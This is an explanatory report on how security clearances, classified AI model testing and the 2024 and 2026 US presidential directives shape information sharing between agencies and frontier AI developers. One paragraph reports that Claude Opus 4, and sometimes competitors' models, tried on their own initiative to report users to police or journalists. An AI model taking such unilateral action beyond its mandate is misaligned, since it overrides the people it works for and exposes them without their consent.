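# Security clearances and classified information channels between governments and AI developers

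## How official secrecy and security clearances work

Governments and AI companies exchange secrets through formal arrangements: background checks on company staff, approvals for the companies themselves, secret tests of AI models, and contracts with military and intelligence agencies. The United States originally built most of these arrangements for the makers of aircraft, satellites and weapons. Since 2024 it has extended them to developers, meaning companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI that build frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time).

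Each side knows things that the other does not. Developers know how they trained their models, what the models can do and where the safeguards fail. Officials know about weapons design, foreign spying and code-breaking, and much of that knowledge is classified, meaning that the government has formally marked it secret because its disclosure would harm national security. LawAI, a legal research institute, mapped the country's AI security experts in *Building AI Surge Capacity* and concluded that most of them work outside government, while the teams inside are small and overstretched. Companies have a gap of their own. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, drew on the views of more than 20 industry leaders, officials and other experts, and argued that developers face threats from hostile states that no single company can handle. They want agencies to share classified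 threat intelligence, which is information about who is attacking or spying on a target, and how. (Some of the authors work for firms that sell AI security services, a conflict that the paper discloses.)

### What the government can classify

Most US government secrecy rests on Executive Order 13526, which President Obama issued in December 2009. The order sets three classification levels according to the harm to national security that a leak could reasonably be expected to cause: damage for Confidential, serious damage for Secret, and exceptionally grave damage for Top Secret (Information Security Oversight Office, *Classified National Security Information*, 2009). Officials with significant doubt about whether to classify information must leave it unclassified, and if they have significant doubt about the level, they must choose the lower one.

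Some classified material has restrictions beyond its classification level. Sensitive compartmented information (SCI) mostly concerns intelligence sources and methods, and special access programs restrict access to particular projects. A Top Secret clearance alone does not grant access to either; the agency responsible for the compartment or program must approve each person separately.

A clearance alone does not entitle anyone to read a given document. *Acronyms and Definitions*, a section of the industrial security rule in the government's online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), sets three conditions for an "authorized person" at companies that handle classified material. Officials must have found the person eligible, the person must have signed a nondisclosure agreement, and the person must have a need-to-know, which means that a particular task requires the information. For example,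 a cleared engineer who defends a company's servers is not entitled to read a report about missile guidance, even if it is classified at the level of the engineer's clearance.

Only certain officials can make information secret in the first place: the President, the Vice President, agency heads and others whom the President designates, and officials with a written delegation. Company staff cannot, but they must carry existing markings forward. If a cleared employee paraphrases a Secret report in an email, the paraphrase is Secret too.

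The order also limits what those officials may classify, and this limit matters more for AI than the classification levels do. They may classify information only if the government owns it, controls it, produced it, or had it produced. The information must also fall within a listed category, such as weapons, intelligence methods, or scientific and technological matters relating to national security.

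Suppose a developer discovers, in its own laboratory and at its own expense, a training method that makes a model far better at breaking into computers. Although the finding plainly bears on national security, officials cannot classify it under the order, because the government does not own or control it and nobody produced it for the government. An official could classify the result if the developer did the same work under a government contract, or if a government laboratory ran the experiment. A contractor whose work yields information that seems to need classification must protect it and send it to the relevant agency, which then has 30 days to decide whether to classify it. In narrow fields, other laws cover more information than the order does, notably the Atomic Energy Act, which has its own category of secrets called Restricted Data.

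The order prohibits officials from classifying information to conceal lawbreaking, save an agency from embarrassment or restrain competition. It also prohibits them from classifying basic scientific research that has no clear relation to national security.

### Secrets that belong to companies

Much of what outsiders cannot learn about frontier models consists of trade secrets rather than classified information. A trade secret is business information that is valuable because competitors lack it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. Training methods and unpublished test results are typical examples. The company decides what to withhold, and it can publish the information at any time or show it to an official who has no clearance. It can also waive its employees' nondisclosure agreements.

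A person who gains access to classified information signs a nondisclosure agreement, usually Standard Form 312, which the eCFR describes as a contract between the individual and the US government. The employer is not a party to it and cannot release anyone from it. A breach can bring criminal, civil and administrative penalties.

A developer therefore needs no clearance to share its own secrets with the government. Clearances matter when the government shares classified information with the developer, and when work combines the developer's knowledge with the government's, such as testing a company's model against what weapons scientists know.

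### Clearing a person

Individuals cannot apply for a clearance themselves. An employer with classified work must request one on the employee's behalf. Under the industrial security rule, the employer must first determine that access is essential to the classified contract. It must also keep requests to the minimum number of people and may not build up a "cache of cleared employees". A developer therefore cannot have fifty safety researchers cleared in case an emergency arises.

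The employee proves US citizenship, gives fingerprints and fills in Standard Form 86, a long questionnaire about their life. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which carries out most of the government's background investigations, then checks records and, where necessary, interviews people. Officials adjudicate the case by weighing the findings against published guidelines and deciding whether access is clearly consistent with national security. After approval, automated checks of records continue for as long as the person holds the clearance. Non-citizens do not qualify for a clearance, though DCSA's *Security Assurances for Personnel & Facilities* describes a narrow exception, for a single project and no higher than Secret.

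Reported waiting times vary greatly depending on who measures them. ClearanceJobs, a recruitment and news site for cleared workers, reported DCSA's average waiting times for company staff in the third quarter of fiscal year 2026 (April to June).

| Stage | Secret | Top Secret |
|---|---|---|
| Initiation | 21 days | 20 days |
| Investigation | 59 days | 97 days |
| Adjudication | 117 days | 126 days |
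| Total | 197 days | 243 days |

The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) gives much shorter times for the same quarter, 40 days for Secret-level cases and 60 for Top Secret ones, but those figures cover only the investigation stage and the fastest 90 percent of cases. Government-wide totals can also mislead because they include very large numbers of military recruits, whose cases pull the averages away from those of company staff, as ClearanceJobs' *A Simple Data Change Could Transform the Security Clearance Process* (2026) points out. For a developer's employee, 197 and 243 days are the better guide. Access to compartments can add more time, and LawAI estimates that Top Secret clearance with SCI access takes from six months to over a year.

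Officials may grant temporary eligibility before the investigation ends if they have found nothing adverse about the applicant. This eligibility normally lasts no more than a year.

### Clearing a company

A company needs a facility clearance before any employee can see classified material on its behalf. This clearance is a judgment about the organization more than the building. Under the eCFR's *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information*, a company cannot apply for its own clearance. A government agency or an already cleared contractor must sponsor it, based on a legitimate government requirement for the access. The company must be organized under US law, be located in the United States, and have a record of lawful conduct. Its senior manager, its security officer and the official in charge of guarding against insider threats must hold personal clearances.

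Officials also review foreign ownership, control or influence. The company declares its foreign ties on a form, and officials assess whether a foreign interest has the power to direct its affairs in a way that could expose secrets or harm classified work. A foreign shareholder does not automatically disqualify the company. If the shareholder has too few votes for a board seat, a board resolution excluding it from classified matters may be enough. If a foreign interest effectively controls the company, officials can require much stronger measures, up to transferring its voting rights to cleared US citizens. Cooley GO's *Facility Security Clearance Basics*, a law firm guide, warns that negotiating such a plan lengthens the process, and suggests that start-ups interested in classified work consider limiting foreign investors from the outset. Technology start-ups that raise money around the world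 may already have foreign investors by the time they see this advice.

A facility clearance does not by itself let a company keep classified papers on its premises. Officials approve storage separately, after checking safeguards such as safes and closed areas. SCI requires an accredited secure room, which US officials call a SCIF (sensitive compartmented information facility). A cleared company without suitable space has to send its people elsewhere to read classified papers.

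### An engineer and a Secret report

Suppose an intelligence agency wants an engineer at an AI developer to read its report on a foreign group's attempt to steal model weights. Weights are the numbers a model acquires in training, and anyone who copies them effectively has the model. The report is classified Secret and is outside any compartment. The engineer, who protects the developer's weights, is a US citizen with no clearance, and the developer has never held a classified contract.

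| Approval | Who gives it | Rough time |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsorship of the company | The agency, or a cleared contractor | No set time |
| Facility clearance | DCSA | 180 days on average in 2020; about a year where foreign ownership needs a remedy |
| Engineer's Secret clearance | DCSA | 197 days on average in spring 2026 |
| Security briefing and nondisclosure agreement | The company briefs; the engineer signs before a witness | Hours or days |
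| Need-to-know for this report | Whoever holds the report | No set time |
| A place to read it | DCSA, for storage at the company; otherwise the agency offers a room | No published figure for storage |

The facility clearance figures come from a set of official slides, *Roadmap to Getting a Facility Clearance* (Mudd, Johns and Wagner, 2020), and are probably too low for 2026. The slides assumed that a Secret clearance for a company's key managers took 56 days. The managers submit their forms between day 20 and day 45 of the process, so if their cases now take the industry average of 197 days, the facility clearance alone takes seven or eight months. *Getting a Facility Clearance*, a recruitment firm's blog post by Jones, reports that DCSA publishes no current figure and that the agency returned 67 percent of application packages as incomplete.

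The engineer's investigation can overlap with the company's, because a company may put forward staff who need access while it is still negotiating a contract. The whole sequence might therefore take eight months if all goes well and over a year if foreign ownership causes problems, which is much longer than it takes to copy stolen weights.

Agencies have quicker options, including temporary approvals for both companies and people. The Department of Homeland Security also runs a separate program for critical infrastructure, meaning essential systems such as power plants and banks. Its rule, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *DHS CCIPP*, allows the department to clear private-sector staff for cybersecurity briefings and handle most of a company security officer's duties. A developer would have to qualify as a critical infrastructure partner, and approval under the program does not count as a facility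 clearance for other purposes. The simplest option is often to write the warning in unclassified form. Executive Order 13526 directs agencies to do this whenever practicable, or to put the classified part in a separate annex.

The need-to-know rule governs every conversation the engineer has about the report. The engineer may discuss the contents, in an approved place, with a colleague who holds a Secret clearance, has signed the agreement and needs the information for the same task. A developer new to this work may have no such colleague. The engineer may tell everyone else only what the agency marked as unclassified, since each part of a classified document should carry its own marking. If the report gives an internet address that the thieves used, and that detail is Secret, the engineer cannot enter it into the company's ordinary firewall or ask a colleague to block it without disclosing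 it. The agency would first have to release the address in a form that the company can use.

Staff can go on discussing the company's own records, such as server logs that already showed suspicious traffic, but the engineer cannot add that a Secret report confirms their suspicion. This restriction applies even if the report leaks to the press, because under the order an unauthorized disclosure does not automatically declassify anything. An engineer who thinks the classification is unjustified can challenge it through a formal procedure that bars retaliation, but must keep the information secret in the meantime.

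Secret information now passes between US agencies and developers through four channels. The first is cleared staff, who can, among other things, read reports of this kind. The second is the classified evaluation, a test of an AI model whose questions, methods or results are secret. Agencies also pass threat intelligence to developers, sometimes in classified form, and developers sell models to agencies for use on classified networks. Without such channels, officials mostly have to rely on what developers tell them about their own models, with little means of checking it. The channels may reduce that reliance, but they may also tie officials and developers into a relationship that nobody outside can check, since the evidence about how well it works is often secret.

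## The presidential directives of 2024 and 2026

Three presidential directives govern much of what passes between US agencies and developers. President Biden signed National Security Memorandum 25 (the 2024 memorandum) on 24 October 2024. President Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity (the June 2026 order) on 2 June 2026. Three days later, he signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (the 2026 memorandum), which replaced the 2024 memorandum.

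All three directives are instructions from a president to his own agencies. They can require the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers signals intelligence and secures classified networks, to build a test for AI models, but none requires a developer to hand over a model. Each also states that it creates no rights enforceable in court, so a developer could not use it to sue an agency that failed to pass on a promised warning.

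### Testing under the 2024 memorandum

The government was to learn about frontier models mainly by testing them. In *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, President Biden (2024) gave the central role to the AI Safety Institute, an office within the Commerce Department's standards agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Section 3.3 made the institute the government's primary contact with developers for voluntary testing before and after a model's release. The institute was also to lead unclassified pre-release tests, covering hacking, biological and chemical weapons, and a model's ability to act on its own. The institute had 180 days to seek tests of at least two unreleased models, "subject to private sector cooperation", which meant that developers could refuse.

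Classified testing went to agencies that already held the relevant secrets. The NSA had to develop rapid classified tests of how far a model could help attackers break into computers. The Energy Department was to "seek to develop" tests of nuclear and radiological risks, mainly through the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which runs the nuclear weapons laboratories. The tests could draw on nuclear secrets classed as Restricted Data. Once the NNSA had a frontier model at a suitable classification level, the department had 30 days to finish a first evaluation.

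For chemical and biological weapons, Biden ordered only a roadmap towards classified tests and a pilot project to provide facilities. The planners had to consider how to prevent anyone from mistaking the tests for weapons development, which is difficult when a government laboratory asks a model how to make a pathogen more dangerous.

Biden set the deadlines as a number of days from signature, which gives these dates:

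| Task | Responsible | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Review whether intelligence priorities cover threats to the AI sector | National Security Council staff; Office of the Director of National Intelligence | 22 January 2025 |
| Capability for classified hacking tests | NSA | 21 February 2025 |
| Capability for nuclear and radiological tests | Energy Department | 21 February 2025 |
| Voluntary tests of at least two unreleased models | AI Safety Institute | 22 April 2025 |
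| List of ways foreign actors could disrupt the AI supply chain | Office of the Director of National Intelligence | 22 April 2025 |
| Roadmap for classified chemical and biological tests | Energy; Homeland Security; AI Safety Institute | 22 May 2025 |
| Pilot facilities for those tests | Energy Department | 21 July 2025 |
| First reports to the President on test findings | AI Safety Institute; Energy Department | 21 July 2025 |

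Agencies that tested models had to send their results to the institute within 30 days, subject to the rules protecting classified information. If an agency concluded that a model could seriously harm public safety, the institute was the primary channel for telling the developer. Suppose the NSA had found in a classified test that an unreleased model could break into a type of industrial control system through a flaw known only to the NSA. The institute would have received the result and contacted the company. If the company had no cleared staff, it could have learned only what the NSA was willing to release in unclassified form, perhaps that the model was dangerous in this area, with little explanation of why.

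Each agency that wanted to use a model for its own national security work had to judge for itself whether the model was fit. The institute had no part in that assessment.

### Warnings to developers about foreign spies

Section 3.2 of the 2024 memorandum dealt with theft. Biden stated that foreign states almost certainly aimed to obtain American AI advances, and that competitors had used research collaborations, investment schemes, insiders and cyber espionage. He ordered a review of intelligence priorities and a list of weak points in the supply chain. He also told the committee that screens foreign investments to consider whether a deal would give a foreign actor access to training techniques or model weights.

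In a fact sheet issued the same day, *Biden-Harris Administration Outlines Coordinated Approach to Harness Power of AI* (2024), the White House wrote that the memorandum directed agencies to give AI developers the "timely cybersecurity and counterintelligence information" they needed to protect their inventions. The public text of the memorandum contains no such duty. The nearest passages are a general policy of providing "appropriate Government assistance" where necessary, and instructions to reduce supply chain risks and to publish unclassified guidance on known threats "where appropriate".

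The fact sheet also said that spying on competitors' operations against the AI sector was now a top-tier intelligence priority. The public text only orders officials to review the priorities and recommend changes.

Both commitments may be in the memorandum's classified annex, which Biden described publicly only as covering additional sensitive issues, including how to counter adversaries' use of AI. If the duty to warn developers is there, a company without clearances could not find out which agency had to warn it or how quickly. Otherwise, the promise was made only in a non-binding fact sheet for the press. In either case, outsiders had no published deadline or named agency by which to judge whether the warnings arrived. Some readers would not have noticed that the wording came from the fact sheet, because press coverage such as GovCIO Media's *New White House Memo Directs National Security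 Agencies on AI* attributed it to the memorandum.

The firmest commitment in the public text to share information with developers concerned their own products. After testing an unreleased model, the AI Safety Institute had to give the developer feedback on the risks it found and possible remedies before release.

### What agencies carried out before June 2026

Every deadline in the table fell after Biden left office on 20 January 2025, so carrying out the memorandum was left almost entirely to the Trump administration. Trump kept it in force for more than 16 months.

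In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick restructured the institute and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to a hearing charter from the House Science Committee (2026), he kept its role as industry's primary government contact for AI testing and research, along with its unclassified evaluations of hacking, biological and chemical risks. He also asked it to lead evaluations of foreign models.

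Anthropic and OpenAI had signed testing agreements with the institute in August 2024, two months before the memorandum, and later renegotiated them to match CAISI's new instructions. PYMNTS reported in *Tech Giants Open Frontier AI Models to Federal National Security Tests* that CAISI had completed more than 40 pre-release model evaluations by May 2026. Biden had asked for only two, although the total does not show how many took place by April 2025.

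The classified work is harder to follow because Biden required the agencies to report to the President, not the public, so an agency could miss a deadline without any outsider learning of it. Some capacity existed by June 2026. *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, Horizon's guide for specialists considering government work, cited reports that the NSA's AI Security Center was working with CAISI on evaluations. It also noted that the Energy Department's laboratories had been the first to host frontier models in classified settings. Neither fact shows when the agencies could first run the tests Biden had ordered.

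Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 kept the same broad division of labor. It recommended that CAISI lead evaluations of frontier models for national security risks, in partnership with developers and with agencies with expertise in hacking and in chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. It also recommended that the Defense Department, the Department of Homeland Security, CAISI and the intelligence agencies work with leading developers to protect AI from hackers and insider threats.

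The plan also proposed a channel that Biden's public text lacked, an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center, led by Homeland Security, to spread intelligence about AI security threats across critical infrastructure. It called for agencies to share known AI vulnerabilities with the private sector "as appropriate". It also called for new security standards, again with CAISI among the contributors, for data centers that would run AI on the government's most sensitive data. These were recommendations without dates, so they were weaker than the memorandum's instructions, but they show that the new administration still expected Commerce to lead the testing.

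### The June 2026 order

That expectation weakened in the spring of 2026, after Anthropic's Claude Mythos found thousands of unknown flaws in widely used software. Anthropic delayed the model's public release and gave about 150 organizations an early version so they could repair their systems. In May, *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (Nextgov/FCW, 2026) relayed a Washington Post report that the spy agencies and the Commerce Department disagreed about who should test such models.

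Trump's answer, set out in the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, favored the security agencies. Section 3 gave 60 days, until 1 August 2026, to three bodies: the Treasury, the NSA, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian government networks. They had to build a classified benchmarking process for measuring how good AI models are at hacking, and set the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director makes the determination after consulting other officials. The three bodies also had to design a voluntary framework with developers, which works in stages:

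1. A developer may ask the government whether a model still under development would be a covered frontier model.
2. If it would, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". The government's access comes with requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and the protection of intellectual property.
3. The developer and the government together choose the trusted partners that will get early access, with the aim of strengthening the defenses of critical infrastructure.

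The order sets a maximum of 30 days but no minimum, so a developer that gave the government access for one day would comply. The period ends when the model goes to trusted partners, which may be well before the public can use it. Breaking Defense, in *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026), described the 30 days more loosely as running up to publication. It also reported that an earlier draft had allowed 90 days, and that Trump rejected the draft hours before a planned signing because he feared slowing American companies in their race with China. David Sacks, a White House adviser who reportedly led the opposition to the draft, argued that developers could comply with a 30-day period without delaying their releases.

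The order is vaguer about what developers will learn in return. It has agencies share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), by contrast, describes a benchmark "against which industry may assess their models". A company that could run the benchmark itself would see how its model failed or succeeded, and would presumably need cleared staff and a secure place to run it. The order's wording would allow officials to run the test and tell the company only the result, or nothing. As in 2024, the fact sheet offers developers more than the directive does, but only the directive binds the agencies.

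A separate provision in section 2 created a more practical two-way channel. It required the Treasury, working with the NSA, CISA and other officials, to form a clearinghouse within 30 days where the AI industry and infrastructure operators can voluntarily cooperate to find and confirm software flaws and distribute fixes.

Section 3 of the order ends with a provision that nothing in the section may be read as authorizing mandatory licensing or approval of new models. Critics doubt that this makes the whole scheme voluntary. Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, a policy group, pointed out that the NSA applies the label using a secret benchmark that companies cannot contest. In a post quoted by Breaking Defense, he wrote that companies can decline the program but not the label.

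Koopman is right about the label, since the NSA could test any publicly available model without the developer's help. But the order attaches no penalty or duty to the label. Its effect will depend on how other officials use it under other laws, which the licensing clause does not restrict. Later in June 2026, as Horizon noted, the Commerce Department used export controls to limit foreign access to a particular frontier model. Horizon does not connect that restriction to a finding under the order, but the restriction shows that the government can restrict a model without a licensing scheme.

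Mingyan Liu raised a different objection in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). The NSA's director helps set the standard and also decides which models meet it, so nobody outside the agencies can catch a mistake. Liu proposed having federally funded research centers check the assessments. These centers already have secure facilities and do not depend on developers for money. Their review would add an independent view without making the benchmark public, but it would take some extra time.

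By late August it was still unclear how much of the program was running. The White House had told developers that month that the program would exclude open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, but the framework had not been published. NSA deputy director Tim Kosiba told a conference on 27 August that "we want access to all the models" and described many conversations with developers. Defense One reported in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) that he did not say whether any company had given the agency an unreleased model.

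### The 2026 memorandum

The June 2026 order mostly concerns what the government learns about models. Section 4(c) of the second text, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), covers help for developers in protecting their models. It gave four officials 120 days to develop partnerships with "willing private-sector companies" to secure the most advanced American AI. The officials were the Secretary of War (the defense secretary's current title), the Secretary of Energy, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA's director, who was to act through the AI Security Center. One threat the memorandum names is distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on the answers of a better one, copying much of its ability without stealing its weights.

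The partnerships may include:

- sharing threat intelligence
- joint red-teaming, in which government and company staff attack an AI system to find its weaknesses
- help with vetting personnel
- joint security research that companies could not undertake alone
- stronger physical and digital security for data centers
- technical support like that which defense contractors receive.

This is a much more concrete offer than anything in the public text of 2024. The officials had to develop partnerships, but every item on the list is optional. An agency could meet the section's requirement by holding joint exercises with one developer, without ever sharing threat intelligence. Companies are also free to decline.

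Help with vetting could matter to a developer worried about spies on its staff, but vetting is not the same as a security clearance. It could simply mean that an agency checks an employee's background for the company. The public texts of Biden's directive and Trump's two directives do not shorten the long waits for clearances at companies, so an engineer who needs to read a Secret report about a theft attempt would get access no sooner. Biden's directive mentioned faster clearances, but only to help agencies recruit their own AI specialists. Trump's memorandum orders a reserve of outside AI experts whom agencies can call on, but does not specify how its members would obtain clearances.

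The deadline for the partnerships was 3 October 2026. The memorandum does not require anyone to announce them, and the public evidence from around that date is indirect. Kosiba's account in August shows that the NSA was talking to developers, but mostly about access to their models. On 4 October, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, infrastructure operators and civil society groups. Geller (2026), in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*, noted that CISA had no visible place in it. The announcement may reflect progress on the partnerships, or a need for better coordination because progress was slow, so it does not show whether the four officials met their deadline.

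Section 3(f) rescinded the 2024 memorandum "and associated guidance". The White House justified this in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), by calling Biden's text outdated and blaming it for ideological mandates and dependence on single suppliers. The new memorandum puts more weight on buying and using AI. Agencies must bring in the most advanced models from several vendors and ensure no company can disable or alter a system the military depends on. They must also end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies whose conduct repeatedly conflicts with the policy, although temporary waivers may preserve testing arrangements and threat intelligence sharing.

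The White House also promised a new classified annex within 90 days, by 3 September 2026. The annex might contain firmer requirements to share intelligence, or testing requirements that the public text lacks. Readers without security clearances can't be sure what it contains, as was the case with Biden's annex.

### From Commerce to the NSA

In 2024 a civilian office in the Commerce Department acted as the intermediary between developers and the security agencies. It dealt with the companies, received other agencies' test results and passed on serious findings. Section 3 of the June 2026 order mentions Commerce only to require the Treasury, the NSA and CISA to consult it through NIST, and the 2026 memorandum does not mention Commerce.

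The rescission also removed the rule that agencies send their test results to Commerce within 30 days. It ended the standing presidential orders on testing models for nuclear risks and on the chemical and biological roadmap, and the public texts of 2026 contain no direct replacement for either. The new benchmark covers only hacking, so the June 2026 order would not cover a model that was mediocre at hacking but excellent at helping someone make a pathogen. The Energy Department can still test models for nuclear risks under its existing legal powers, and the AI Action Plan still recommends evaluations of weapons risks, but no published presidential deadline now requires them.

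One practical argument for the change is that the NSA has long experience of breaking into and defending computer systems, so it can judge a model's hacking ability without relying heavily on the developer's account. The disadvantage is that people without a clearance learn less about the results. CAISI had published some of its findings, including evaluations of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. On 26 June, Senator Ted Budd (2026) wrote to two White House officials about reports, which he attributed to the Wall Street Journal, that CAISI had been told to stop publishing. He praised the NSA's expertise and asked the White House to let CAISI continue its work alongside the agency and publish where possible. OpenAI and others in the industry also argued that a civilian agency should run the evaluations, according to Horizon.

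The Commerce Department still has a role. Neither 2026 text abolishes CAISI or cancels its agreements with developers, and Horizon judged that the department had become more central again within weeks of the two directives. CAISI can keep testing models if companies continue to send them, but the NSA's director now decides which models are dangerous enough to count as covered frontier models.

| | 2024 memorandum | June 2026 order and 2026 memorandum |
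|---|---|---|
| Who tests | AI Safety Institute for unclassified tests; NSA for hacking and Energy for nuclear risks in classified ones; chemical and biological tests at the planning stage | Treasury, NSA and CISA build a hacking benchmark; the NSA's director makes the determination |
| Who shares what | Developers may offer models before release; agencies send results to the institute, which gives developers feedback | Developers may offer covered frontier models for up to 30 days; agencies share assessments "as appropriate" and may share threat intelligence |
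| What binds whom | Agencies have dated duties to test and report; developers have none | Agencies have dated duties to build the benchmark, framework and partnerships; developers have none, but cannot refuse the label |
| What is secret | The annex and the classified tests | The annex and the benchmarking process |

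## The case that classified channels make governments less dependent on companies

Biden and Trump gave the testing of frontier models to different agencies, but both told officials to work more closely with developers, partly in secret. Supporters of this policy expect it to leave officials less dependent on company accounts that they cannot check. No single author sets out the whole case. Pieced together from officials, think tanks and developers, it runs like this:

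1. Officials who hear only what companies say in public cannot tell a warning from an advertisement.
2. They can judge some dangers only by comparing what a model knows with what the government keeps secret.
3. Companies will tell cleared officials things that they would never publish.
4. Developers who learn how spies and hackers are attacking them protect their models better.
5. Officials and developers who deal with each other routinely will trust each other in a crisis.

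If all five claims hold, a government with classified channels learns more, from more directions, and relies less on any one company's word.

### Warnings and advertisements

Suppose a developer announces that its new model is unusually good at finding flaws in software. The announcement may be an honest warning, but it also promotes the model to customers and investors as a powerful product. An official with no access to the model has little basis for deciding how seriously to take the announcement.

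Officials had this problem less often with radar or nuclear power, because the government paid for or guided much of the work. The 2024 memorandum states that the recent shift in AI happened "mostly outside of Government". Vivek Chilukuri contrasted AI developers with the defense industry in *Noteworthy* (2024), a commentary on the memorandum by analysts at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. He wrote that arms makers sell mainly to the government, whereas AI developers govern themselves and sell mostly to private buyers, and concluded that Washington and the companies needed a new model of "cogovernance, cooperation, and information-sharing". *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (Egan, Michaels and Withers, 2025) calls AI risk "a public problem in private hands", because the government has the duty to protect the country but the companies have the technical knowledge.

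A company's silence can mislead officials too. Anthropic drew criticism in 2025 after disclosing that its model Claude Opus 4, when prompted to show initiative, often tried to report serious misconduct by users to the police or journalists. As Egan and colleagues note, later tests found that several competitors' models sometimes did the same. An official relying on published reports would have thought Anthropic's model was unusual, when Anthropic had merely been more open. Such criticism also gives every developer a reason to publish less.

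### Dangers that officials can judge only with secret knowledge

If a model gives a user instructions for part of a nuclear weapon, the developer's own staff cannot judge whether the instructions would work. That judgment requires weapons scientists, whose knowledge is largely classified. This is why the NNSA, which runs the weapons laboratories, has assessed Anthropic's models for nuclear risks.

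Caleb Withers, another analyst who commented for CNAS, called classified evaluations "necessary to understand the full extent of risks" from models in the hands of American adversaries. One of his reasons is that a model often becomes much more capable in a specialized field when its user supplies good data from that field, and governments hold much of the best data on weapons and hacking. A foreign state that stole a model could combine it with its own secret files. US agencies have comparable files, so they can estimate how much the state would gain. A company that tests the model without such data may underestimate the danger.

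The case is strongest for nuclear weapons. In other fields, open work can reveal a good deal. Egan and colleagues themselves cite an unclassified test of troubleshooting in virology laboratories, on which OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 percent of experts. People without clearances could see that this result was alarming. Classified knowledge would help them work out how far such skill would take someone who wanted to build a weapon.

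### What companies will disclose in private

Companies have ordinary reasons to keep quiet about their models. *Beyond Corporate Promises*, a paper from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, cites the fear of helping competitors and the fear of damaging their reputations by reporting harm that their systems caused. The paper suggests that CAISI or the Commerce Department's export control bureau could receive sensitive information and pass it to agencies able to act on it.

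Developers could use that arrangement without clearances, but clearances let officials speak freely too. An official who knows from intelligence reports that a foreign spy service wants a particular training technique can ask a cleared engineer how well the company guards it and explain why the question matters. With an uncleared engineer, the official would have to keep the question vague, so the answer would probably be vague too.

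Secrecy protects a company from its competitors and the press but not from the government, so a clearance would not ease a company's worry that the government's findings might expose it to liability or regulation. Egan and colleagues relay a report that, for this reason, lawyers advised one frontier developer against helping the government assess chemical, biological and nuclear risks.

### Warnings that developers can use

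Gekker and colleagues write that developers have "limited access to classified threat intelligence". They estimate that a company could protect its model weights from highly sophisticated attackers within two to three years at its own expense, but that protection against the best-funded states would take at least five years and need active help from national security agencies.

Better protection does not in itself make officials less dependent on companies. The connection comes from what companies send back. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a study from the research organization RAND, sketch how an exchange might work:

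1. An intelligence agency learns of a campaign of fraudulent emails aimed at AI developers. It writes a "tearline", a version of the secret report that leaves out sources and methods.
2. A lead agency passes the tearline to the developers' security teams.
3. Each team searches its own systems and reports what it found, even if it found nothing.
4. The lead agency combines the answers, removes the companies' names and sends the results to the intelligence agencies.
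5. Companies that found traces of the attack receive more detail.

Each developer sees only its own network, so none could tell officials that the same group is probing three companies at once. Officials who collect the answers from all three might discover it.

The RAND researchers are more cautious than the developers about how much information to send. People they interviewed complained that government warnings were sometimes irrelevant or impossible to act on, and too many reports can make it hard for a security team to find the one it needs. One industry expert said that agencies send too much technical detail that companies can find themselves, and wanted more broad assessments that help executives make decisions, such as how determined a foreign state is to steal a model. Clearances allow deeper discussions, but only with the few people who hold them. These concerns favor sharing threat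 intelligence through well-chosen reports, many of them unclassified.

### Contact before a crisis

An emergency leaves no time to arrange clearances or build working relationships. Gekker and colleagues recommend exercises that simulate events such as the theft of a model or tampering with its training. Participants would learn who has the authority to cut off access to a model or halt further training, and get to know the people they would have to call. Egan and colleagues also want regular exercises that include nonprofit groups as well as companies and agencies.

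This part of the case has the least evidence behind it. People who have rehearsed together plausibly respond faster, but neither paper measures the effect for AI. The purpose of the contact also matters. The 2026 memorandum calls for "deep, proactive" relationships with AI companies, but according to Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026), the purpose is to get the newest models to national security staff sooner. Officials who get to know a company as eager customers may not be the best people to question its claims.

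### What Anthropic and OpenAI requested in 2025

Developers themselves asked for many of these channels. In early 2025 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy invited advice on its planned AI Action Plan. Anthropic (2025) replied on 6 March and OpenAI (2025) a week later. Both asked for classified threat intelligence and faster clearances, but on different terms.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
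|---|---|---|
| Threat intelligence | Classified and unclassified channels between developers and intelligence agencies, carrying observations from both sides | Classified intelligence on threats from hostile states, as part of a partnership overseen by the Commerce Department |
| Clearances | Faster personal clearances for industry staff | Faster facility clearances for developers committed to national security work |
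| Testing | Classified computing and an expert team within government | Testing facilities on the secure premises of federal agencies |
| Obligation to take part | Compulsory testing if evidence shows critical national security risks | "purely voluntary and optional" |

Anthropic listed clearances among measures to protect developers from theft. OpenAI asked for them in a chapter on selling AI to the government. It wanted to build custom models trained on classified data, and complained about the wait for a facility clearance. Officials can question an engineer who is cleared to discuss an attack. But if they clear a company to build a custom model, it becomes a supplier, and they may learn little about its other models as a result.

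OpenAI also presented its partnership as an exchange. The government would gain knowledge and access, and participating companies would get an easier route to government contracts and protection from liability and from state rules on the security of frontier models. Liability protection would address the legal worry that clearances do not resolve, but it would also weaken the states' ability to hold developers accountable. OpenAI acknowledged that only Congress could override state law.

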